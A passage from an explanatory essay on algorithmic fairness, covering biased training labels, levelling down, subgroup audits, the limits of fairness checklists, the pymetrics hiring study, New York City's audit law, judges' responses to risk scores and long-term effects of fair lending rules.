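Developers who know that their records are biased often try to correct them, commonly by resampling the training data until each group has the same base rate. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using data from an experiment in which economists sent about 40,000 invented résumés to US employers. The résumés were comparable except for age, but employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones.

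Classifiers trained on the resampled data could appear fair by standard measures. When the researchers also corrected the test data, they found an absolute disparity of about 10%. The original test had counted employers' decisions as correct, so an older applicant whom an employer rejected because of her age counted as someone who deserved rejection.

Sariola and colleagues give an invented example of what this does to false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant whom the classifier picks although the label says she should not get a callback:

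| | Labelled "no callback" | Picked anyway | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, employers' labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, employers' labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

Correcting 40 labels raises the gap from 10 points to 31, even though the classifier's picks stay the same. This is because most of the older applicants who had been counted as wrong picks deserved a callback, and many of the younger applicants who had been counted as correct picks did not.

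Their own remedy estimates how much age affected each applicant's chance, then changes the labels of the most affected applicants until the callback rates match. Training on these labels reduced disparities by up to 60% compared with the usual resampling. But the method relies on knowing that equal callback rates were right, which the economists had ensured by making the two age groups equally qualified. An ordinary employer doesn't know the right rates, and nobody can observe how the same applicant would have fared at another age.

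Enforcing a formula on biased records can also rule out the most accurate model. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) shows that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier may violate equalized odds on the biased data even if it meets that standard on accurate data. Developers who insist on equalized odds will then reject it. With true base rates of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the model selected under equalized odds agreed with the most accurate classifier on only about 42% of minority cases.

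Bad labels can also make a fair tool look unfair. Mishra and Gorana (2021) found in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* that speech recognition systems in India seemed to work differently for urban and rural speakers. The difference disappeared after a rigorous and expensive cleaning of the transcripts used to grade the systems. Amsterdam's welfare project had a similar problem because its labels were subjective. A failed audit is therefore a reason to check the labels before changing the model.

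### Making everyone equally badly off

A tool can satisfy a fairness formula on perfectly accurate records and still make people worse off. Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. If each group has 1,000 patients with cancer, the test misses 100 in the first group and 300 in the second. This violates equal opportunity, which here requires the test to find the same share of cancers in both groups. The hospital could comply by ignoring 200 of the cancers it now finds in the first group. That would close the gap, but 200 more people would go undiagnosed and no one in the second group would benefit.

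A system can satisfy a fairness formula by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group, which philosophers call levelling down. No hospital would do this on purpose, but *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods do it routinely. These methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies the formula, and making the better-served group worse off is often the way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy.

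Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the software counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so that without a fairness rule it flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. It now has three ways to narrow the gap:

| Change | Effect on cancers found | Effect on false alarms | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 10 patients at 40% risk in the worse-served group | 4 more | 6 more | 2 |
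| Flag 100 patients at 5% risk in the worse-served group | 5 more | 95 more | 90 |
| Stop flagging 10 patients at 60% risk in the better-served group | 6 fewer | 4 fewer | 2 |

The software will start with patients near the 50% line in both groups. It will turn to the 5% patients only if it runs out of patients closer to that line, so the two groups' rates usually meet somewhere between their starting values. In the screening example, the shared rate might be 80%.

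Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the guides to two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public income and credit data. The methods raised the chosen rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the loss was avoidable. They also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. Developers can miss such losses because fairness reports tend to give only the difference between groups, which is zero whether both groups are at 90% or both are at 70%.

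A tool that can't do its job may also look fair. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms on invented résumés and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives nearly everyone the same score satisfies statistical parity but does not help qualified applicants.

A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake and nothing else, could accept levelling down, but few philosophers hold that view. Most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, and others would give priority to the worst off or try to bring everyone up to a decent minimum. None of these other views gives a reason to miss cancers that a test could find, unless doing so helps someone. For example, if a hospital has only 500 scans, taking some from one group lets it offer them to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues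 exclude such cases from their criticism of levelling down because one group's loss produces the other's gain.

They propose "levelling up" instead, which sets a minimum rate for every group. The hospital might require the test to find at least 85% of cancers in each group. Nothing would change for the first group, and the test would find 150 more cancers in the second. If it had to find them among patients at 5% risk, it would flag 3,000 more people, 2,850 of whom would not have cancer. That may be worthwhile if the follow-up is a safe, cheap scan, but not if it is a risky biopsy. Better data on the second group might let the test find as many cancers with fewer false alarms, though this would take longer.

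A minimum also leaves a gap of five percentage points, so the test would fail a strict equality rule even though it would serve patients far better than a test that passed. Choosing the minimum is a moral decision, and so is choosing a tolerance.

### Unfairness inside the groups

Developers have to decide which groups to compare, and a tool can treat those groups equally while treating people within them very differently. Consider a lender that approves only Black men and white women:

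| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants approved | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can satisfy statistical parity by race and by sex while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Real cases are less extreme, but racial and gender biases do combine. Webster cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which AI models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. In another study he cites, several leading language models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An audit that compared only women with men could have missed the lower scores for Black men.

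Michael Kearns and his co-authors called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018 and proposed a way to search for it. The auditor chooses a large family of subgroups, such as every combination of race, sex and age band, then trains a second model to predict the lender's decisions from those characteristics alone. A model given only race or only sex can do no better than guess, but one given both can predict every decision, and its rule shows which subgroups the lender treats differently. For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people who should not have been flagged. The developers can then adjust the tool and the auditor can search again until she finds no large violation.

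Kearns and his co-authors also proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, so auditors have to rely on learning methods that usually work but may miss something. Auditors may also have too little data. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 kinds, so the benefits office's 2,000 claims would average about two per kind. An auditor who tests 1,000 subgroups separately at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the tool is perfectly fair.

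The method multiplies each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a one-point gap for half the population. This keeps the auditor from mistaking random variation in small subgroups for unfairness, but it gives the weakest protection to small minorities, who may need it most. She also can't check for disparities across characteristics that nobody recorded. Comparing ever smaller groups eventually leads to individual fairness, which relies on a disputed similarity metric.

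### Why a longer checklist is not a certificate

Developers could add more formulas to cover what one misses, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can guarantee fairness, in a particular sense of the word.

In their framework, a criterion takes some function of a person's data, averages it in each group, and holds if the averages are equal. For statistical parity, the function is 1 if the tool flags the person and 0 if it doesn't. Error-rate balance makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome. The theorem states that if the two groups' data differ at all, then however many criteria of this kind hold, there is another that fails. The proof has four steps:

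1. Represent each group's data as a single point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. A mathematical tool called a characteristic kernel does this in such a way that different data always give different points.
2. Draw an arrow from one group's point to the other's. The data differ, so the arrow has some length.
3. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If the criterion holds, the answer is zero, so the arrow is at right angles to that direction.
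4. Now measure along the arrow itself. The answer is its full length, which is more than zero, so this new criterion fails.

Similarly, a drone hovering 100 metres directly above you is zero metres away if you measure only north-south and east-west distance.

Suppose the only check is whether two groups have the same average on some risk factor. In group A, a quarter of people score 0, half score 50 and a quarter score 100. In group B, half score 0 and half score 100. Both averages are 50, but a tool that flags everyone above 75 will flag 25% of group A and 50% of group B. If the office added a check at 75, groups with more varied scores could pass both checks and still differ. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that for any finite list of checks, some pair of different groups can pass them all, provided the data can take infinitely many values.

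Each claim in the benefits office's table falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains an overpayment and whether the tool flags it. Three numbers (the base rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate) determine the share of claims in each cell. If all three are equal across groups, the groups have the same share of claims in each cell, but this doesn't show which claimants end up there. The theorem also covers only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it leaves out individual fairness and definitions based on causes.

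The larger limitation is that the theorem is about whether the groups' data are identical, which is a much stronger condition than fairness. If one group is older on average, a criterion that compares average ages will fail, but hardly anyone would call that unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. The theorem shows that passing a list of criteria can't rule out a disparity that the list doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that every tool is unfair. People still have to judge whether any such disparity is a wrong.

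Longer lists of criteria do help. Matsui Smola and Smola work out which criteria detect the most and show that adding criteria shrinks the largest difference that could go undetected. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria. But those two criteria were statistical patterns extracted from the data, and two definitions chosen by a court or campaigner wouldn't necessarily detect as much.

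Developers might hope to avoid checklists by removing every trace of group membership from the data, so that any model trained on it would be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this fails when base rates differ. Data with the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, can't help to predict the outcome at all. For a yes-or-no decision, the limit on partial removal is

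|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error gap) / base-rate gap.

The selection gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and the error gap is the larger of the differences in their true positive rates (TPR, or 1 − FNR) and false positive rates. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%, and a tool's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 40 points, the two gaps must add up to at least eight points. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose their criteria deliberately for the people affected.

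### The trouble with optimising a stand-in

Economists and computer scientists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People optimise a stand-in because they can't compute what they want, and the result is good only to the extent that the stand-in matches it.

Selecting extreme cases widens the gap between a measure and what the hospital cares about. Suppose the measure is the sum of what the hospital cares about and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A patient who is two points above average on the measure will be, on average, only one point above average on what matters. Random errors waste places in the programme without favouring either group. The health score's errors were correlated with race, so selecting patients with high scores also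 moved places from Black patients to white ones.

A fairness formula is also a stand-in for fair treatment. When developers haven't tried to reduce a gap in error rates, a small gap is some evidence that the tool treats the groups alike. A small gap is weaker evidence once they train the tool to produce it, because the training may have made the tool miss more cancers or shifted errors onto a subgroup that nobody checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore think such measures are useful for detecting unfairness but risky for choosing which model to deploy.

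Fairness is still worth measuring. The health score's manufacturer changed its target to one that was still a stand-in, but a much better one. Developers can make harmful shortcuts harder by setting minimum rates as well as limiting gaps, and by capping false alarms. An auditor can also hold back a measure that the developers did not train on, as Obermeyer and colleagues in effect did when they compared the scores with blood tests. That measure stays informative only while nobody optimises for it, so auditors will need to keep finding new ones.

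## Can a tool pass its fairness test while the whole system treats people unfairly?

Even with a good target variable and a sensible formula, a developer can test a tool on people who differ from those it will judge. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, built its product around a fairness test and paid outside researchers to check it, and the product passed. When other researchers later examined the software's recommendations in real hiring, the recommendations failed the same test for Black applicants in more than a tenth of the jobs they could check.

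### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how the company turned the games into a hiring model:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best performers in the job play the games.
2. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample drawn from its database.
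3. A data scientist runs the model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who have given their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.
4. If any group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's, the model fails the four-fifths rule. The data scientist then looks for a fairer version, and the company deploys nothing until one passes.
5. Applicants for the job play the games, and the employer learns which of them the model recommends.

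A white paper by pymetrics (2023) states that the company "proactively" removes bias from every algorithm, and compares an AI audit to safety tests on a new car.

Wilson and his colleagues at Northeastern University audited the process in 2020 and published the results in 2021. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of its employees co-wrote the paper. The auditors received the money before delivering any findings and kept control of the methods and results. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the employee data.

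The company and the auditors had agreed on the limits of the audit beforehand. The auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, test combinations of race and sex, or ask whether the games predict performance at work. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use. Leaving out these checks mattered because, as Wilson and colleagues warned, the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job.

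Suppose a model favours risk-takers and recommends 50% of group X and 45% of group Y in the bias group. The ratio is 0.9, so the model passes. If a trading job then attracts mostly risk-takers from group X but a more mixed set of people from group Y, the same model might recommend 80% of the applicants from group X and 50% of those from group Y, a ratio of 0.63.

### One test for each job

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined what the models did in use. pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022, and had no power to veto the findings. Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold, and the company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

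US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. Pooling the jobs can hide a failure, as in this invented example:

| | Recommended in group X | Recommended in group Y | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the fairness test when checked separately, but the vendor can truthfully report that it recommends exactly half of each group overall. A woman in group Y who wants job A gains nothing from her group's advantage in job B.

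Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The position had to fail the four-fifths rule for that group, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

z = (difference in rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the two groups' combined recommendation rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The gap counts if z is at least 1.96 in size. For job A, z is 2.9. With only 20 applicants in each group it would be 1.3, and the same rates would not count.

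They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also made the test stricter to allow for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions, which lowered the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
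| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the models had matched the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions, partly because a gap is easier to confirm statistically in a position with many applicants. Some news coverage has confused the figures. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but it is the share of applications from Black applicants.

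Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the real pattern was roughly like the example of jobs A and B, with a group favoured for some jobs and disfavoured for others. The paper's figures suggest that dilution by jobs with nearly equal rates mattered more, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of group X and 30% of group Y for one of ten jobs, and 60% and 57% for each of the other nine. If all ten attract the same numbers, the pooled rates are 60% and 54.3%, a ratio of 0.90, which hides the job where group Y has half the chance of group X.

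Grouping the jobs into broad occupations also hid most of the disparities. Of the named groups, only architecture and engineering still fell below 0.8.

The results were also worse for some combinations of race and sex, which the 2021 audit had excluded. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.9%, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest rate, which makes the test harder to pass.

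### What the hiring records leave out

Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation under US employment law, but an employer can still defend a test that the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether such a defence would succeed, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work or how well the models predicted it. They also could not establish what caused the adverse impact. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also notes that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be diverse.

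Only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers think they probably undercounted the people affected, because they had to drop the smaller positions and could not count anyone who did not report their race. But if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not, the recommendation rates could be too high or too low. Many of the jobs may also not have been covered by US law, since only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none.

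The study also treats "not recommended" as a rejection, although some recruiters may have looked at those applicants anyway. The records stop in 2022, so they are weak evidence about today's tools, many of which read CVs with language models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

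Even so, the gap between the company's test and its results remains. Every model may have passed the test on the bias group, as the company promised, while some still failed it on actual applicants. pymetrics had told its auditors that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The study doesn't show whether those checks missed the 82 positions or came too late.

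In defence of formal definitions, the four-fifths rule did work for adverse impact once researchers applied it to the right people. The remedy for that problem is to test each job using its own applicants. But no test of a single job would have found the other problem in the pymetrics records.

### Rejected by every employer

Suppose two employers each recommend half of all applicants, and half of each racial group. If they decide independently, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice, but if they use the same model, half will be. Each employer's selection rates are the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks the employers one at a time will see no difference.

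When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. Even models that differed used the same information, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have that result count against them in every application they made to companies using pymetrics during that time.

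The researchers measured systemic rejection, where a person is not recommended for any position she applies to. This happened to 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 who applied to ten. The second figure has had more attention but is based on much less data, since 4% of 522 is only about 20 people.

To see whether these rates were high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what they would be if each position kept its rejection rate but the decisions were independent. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so roughly 3% of people (0.42 to the fourth power) would be rejected on all four applications. Even at a rejection rate of 50%, only 6% would be. The researchers' baseline uses the actual rate for each position, and the observed rate was above it for every number of applications.

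Independence between employers' decisions is a useful baseline but a poor ideal, because if some people really are unsuited to a kind of work, good employers will reject them even without sharing software. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by analysing an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce.

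The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the invented résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make employers agree. Real applicants vary, and those differences may explain some of the extra agreement among the pymetrics models. Without data on job performance, nobody can tell how much.

A simulation gives better evidence that the people rejected everywhere were not hopeless candidates. The researchers had pymetrics run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then looked only at jobs linked to each person's real applications by shared applicants. A person would have to apply to 25 of these jobs to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models decided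 independently.

When employers use the same vendor's hiring models, the harm to a rejected applicant depends on whether the models are right. If a model correctly predicts that she would struggle in a job, a second employer does her no great wrong by also rejecting her. If the model is wrong, she would normally have another chance with an employer who judges her differently, but a shared vendor makes that less likely. The harm need not differ by race or sex, so discrimination law may not help her.

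### What New York City asks auditors to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, so in one respect the law requires more than the pymetrics audit covered.

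But it allows data from several employers to be pooled. In the worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, a vendor gives the auditor data "collected from multiple employers", and the auditor calculates a single set of ratios. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), adds that these employers need not have used the tool for the same type of position. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employer offering job A in the earlier example could therefore publish a ratio of 1.00.

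A decent reason to allow some pooling is that a small firm may have too few applicants for its figures to be reliable, as the calculation with 20 people per group showed. The city could require separate results for every job with enough applicants and pooled results for the rest.

According to the guidance, the law also "does not require any specific actions" based on an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing a bad result might give a rejected applicant grounds to sue, so employers have a reason not to publish it. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers and found audit reports from only 14. Most of the published audits were favourable, and the researchers inferred that companies were withholding the unfavourable ones. An employer can also decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its software, a problem that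 *Null Compliance* (2024) examines.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency responsible has since become more aggressive in general. If it enforces Local Law 144 more aggressively too, more employers will publish audits, but they will still be able to publish pooled ones.

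### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

The pymetrics case involves one vendor and a few years of data. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved more general results about what happens when several fair algorithms are used together. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances.

Their main example is online advertising. Two women are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids according to how likely each person is to buy, so it bids for the first woman 60% of the time and for the second 10%. Each advertiser treats people alike when they are alike in the way that matters to it. But the page has room for only one advertisement, and the shop outbids the employer whenever both bid.

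The first woman sees the job advertisement only when the employer bids and the shop doesn't, which happens 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time. For the second woman, the figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. (These numbers are invented.) The first woman is less than half as likely as the second to hear about the job, even though both are qualified and nobody discriminated in choosing whom to recruit.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two tasks for which people differ, some algorithms that are fair separately become unfair when combined, whatever rule decides between competing bids. Other combinations may still be fair. They also cite field evidence that high demand for women's attention led to uneven delivery of advertisements meant to be gender-neutral.

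An employer that monitors its results by sex might make things worse. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women use the site, 40 of the women are new mothers, and the shop always outbids the employer for them. The job advertisement reaches 60 of the men but only 36 of the women. The employer notices and bids more for women, until it reaches all 60 who aren't new mothers. The advertisement now reaches 60% of men and 60% of women, which satisfies statistical parity, but it still reaches no new mothers. The employer is unlikely to spot this, because it probably doesn't know who has children and may not be allowed to ask.

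A simple change fixes this kind of competition. The website first picks an advertiser at random, without looking at who the visitor is, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If the website picks by tossing a fair coin, both women see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, fewer advertisements appear overall, because the chosen advertiser may not want the space.

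Decisions of the same kind can also be fair individually but unfair in combination. Suppose one student has a 10% chance at each of five colleges and another has a 20% chance, and that ten-point difference is fair given their abilities. If the colleges decide independently, the first student has a 41% chance of getting in somewhere and the second has a 67% chance, so the gap grows from ten points to 26. The gap can't widen like this when every applicant has at least an even chance at each place, but few job seekers have odds that good. In the experiment with invented résumés, companies called back only about a quarter of applicants.

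Equal acceptance rates at each stage don't guarantee equal outcomes across the whole system. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, every member of group B has a 75% chance of getting into a college. Half of group A is certain to get in and the other half has a 50% chance, so group A also averages 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of group B gets at least one place, but only 87.5% of group A does. Members of group A are therefore twice as likely to get no place, even though each college admits the two groups at the same rate. Dwork and Ilvento regard this as partly a technicality, because a second application brings individuals' chances closer together. Even so, a regulator can't work out from each college's figures how many people in each group were rejected everywhere.

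The order of decisions also matters. If a firm hires the first acceptable candidates it sees, then even if it judges each person fairly, friends of current staff will do better because they hear about the job sooner. Shuffling the applications before anyone reads them solves this, if the firm can wait for them all to arrive.

### What judges do with a score

Most of these tools advise a person, who can ignore the advice. Ignoring it might correct a tool's mistakes, though doctors corrected little of the bias in the health score that predicted medical costs instead of illness. It can also cancel a tool's benefits or introduce a disparity that the tool didn't have.

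Since 1976, Kentucky's courts have scored the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges release lower-risk defendants without money bail. If judges had followed the tool in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, so an estimate based on the tool alone would have been about nine times too high.

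The economist Alex Albright used the 2011 reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score, since the scores already existed and the reform added advice only for cases below a cut-off. Albright compares two theories of how judges respond. If they use an algorithm only to predict who will reoffend, advice based on a score they already have should change nothing. But if they also worry about public anger when someone they release commits a crime, the advice should make them more lenient, because they can deflect some of that anger by pointing to the recommendation. Judges did become more lenient in cases just below the cut-off, which fits the second theory.

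The wording on the form affected who went home, even though the predictions stayed the same. A fairness test that measures only scores can't detect this.

The leniency did not reach everyone equally. An earlier study of the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), found that racial disparities in bail grew after it. Judges were more likely to overrule the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also changed their behaviour more than judges elsewhere. Replacing the tool would not have stopped judges from applying the advice unevenly, although *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal* website, attributes the disparities to risk assessment tools.

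The difference between counties can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats anyone differently by race. Suppose the tool rates 100 white and 100 Black defendants as lower-risk and gives the same recommendation for all of them. In one county, 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black defendants appear before a judge who releases 90% of lower-risk people. The rest appear in another county, before a judge who releases 60%. Overall, 84% of the white defendants are released, compared with 66% of the Black defendants. An auditor would find the gap only by comparing bail decisions across the whole state.

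## Does a fairness rule help the people it is meant to protect over time?

A fairness test usually compares groups at one moment, but each decision affects people's chances in later ones. Repaying a loan makes the next one easier to get, while defaulting can make it hard to borrow for years. A rule that gives a group more loans today can therefore leave its members better or worse off when they apply again. Researchers call the study of these effects long-term fairness, and lending is their usual example.

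### Loans that help and loans that harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending:

1. Each applicant has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay.
2. The lender sets a cut-off score for each group and lends to everyone above it.
3. A borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. An applicant whom the lender refuses keeps the same score.
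4. The lender makes a profit on each repaid loan and loses several times as much on each default.

If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, a loan changes their score by an average of 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150, which is positive only if p is above two thirds (about 67%). Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. The lender's average profit is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 80%. A lender that cares only about profit will therefore refuse people whose chance is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would help them on average. A fairness rule can make it lend to them, but a strict rule can also make it lend to people below 67%, whom a loan harms on average.

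Liu and colleagues judge a policy by how it changes a group's average score, counting the members who get no loan. The group improves if the average rises, stagnates if it stays the same and declines if it falls, which they also call "active harm".

Suppose group A has 100 applicants, with 20 at each of five chances of repaying. The last column shows how the group's average score changes if the lender approves everyone in that row and the rows above it.

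| Chance of repaying | Average score change from a loan | Lender's average profit on a loan | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | +10.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 | +14.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 | +11.25 |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | −0.75 |
| 20% | −105 | −3 | −21.75 |

The profit-seeking lender stops after the first row. Group A would do best if the lender stopped after the second, and would decline if the lender continued to the fourth.

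Now suppose that 80% of the applicants in group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 20% chance. The profit-seeking lender approves 80% of group B and 20% of group A, which violates statistical parity. Under a parity rule, it must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable shared rate depends on the size of the groups. If group B has 1,000 applicants, refusing good customers there is expensive, so the lender approves 80% of both groups and group A declines. If group B has only 100 applicants, the most profitable shared rate is 40%, which is also the best rate for group A. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can cause a decline when the protected group is a small enough part of the population and could not benefit from the other group's lending rate.

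Equal opportunity, here meaning approving the same share of would-be repayers in each group, can also lead to too much lending or, less obviously, too little. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants in a disadvantaged group have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 80 have a 5% chance. In another group of 100, half have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. A profit-seeking lender approves 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second, which reaches 83% of the would-be repayers in the first and 56% in the second. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these shares is to cut the disadvantaged group's loans from 20 to about 14.

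Liu and colleagues then simulated the policies using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times the profit, so that the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment, statistical parity did not lower it. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking did not lower it in either case, and the two policies had similar effects on the Black group's scores when the cost was fourfold.

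### Assumptions behind the harm

The finding that a profit-seeking lender never causes a decline depends on assuming that the lender is more cautious than the borrower should be. If a default instead costs the lender no more than a repaid loan earns, perhaps because the interest is very high, the lender profits from anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. That includes people with a 50% to 67% chance, whom its loans harm on average. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call such people "extractive candidates", and their main results also assume that there are none. We can therefore learn little from these models about predatory lending, where a lender that ignores fairness may do the most damage.

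The effect of a refusal matters just as much. Liu and colleagues set it at zero because a refused application lowers a real credit score only slightly compared with a default. But if a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is better than a refusal whenever 225p − 150 is above −50, that is, for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. In the table above, the people with a 60% chance would then lose 15 points on average with a loan instead of 50 with a refusal. Fifty points seems high for a credit score, but refusal can be very harmful in other settings, such as when a patient deteriorates without treatment.

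Lenders may also misjudge applicants, for example by estimating a 60% chance of repayment for someone whose actual chance is 75%. If a lender systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules then help in more cases.

There is therefore no general answer to whether a fairness rule helps. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also reports that fairness constraints in hiring, lending and education can help the groups they are meant to protect, harm them or make no difference, depending on how people and institutions respond.

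### The cost of too little fairness

A lender can also harm itself and its applicants by giving fairness too little weight. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender that chooses how much weight to give fairness, from 0 (only its own losses matter) to 1 (only fairness matters). They ask when a higher weight would later have made the lender or the applicants better off without making either worse off.

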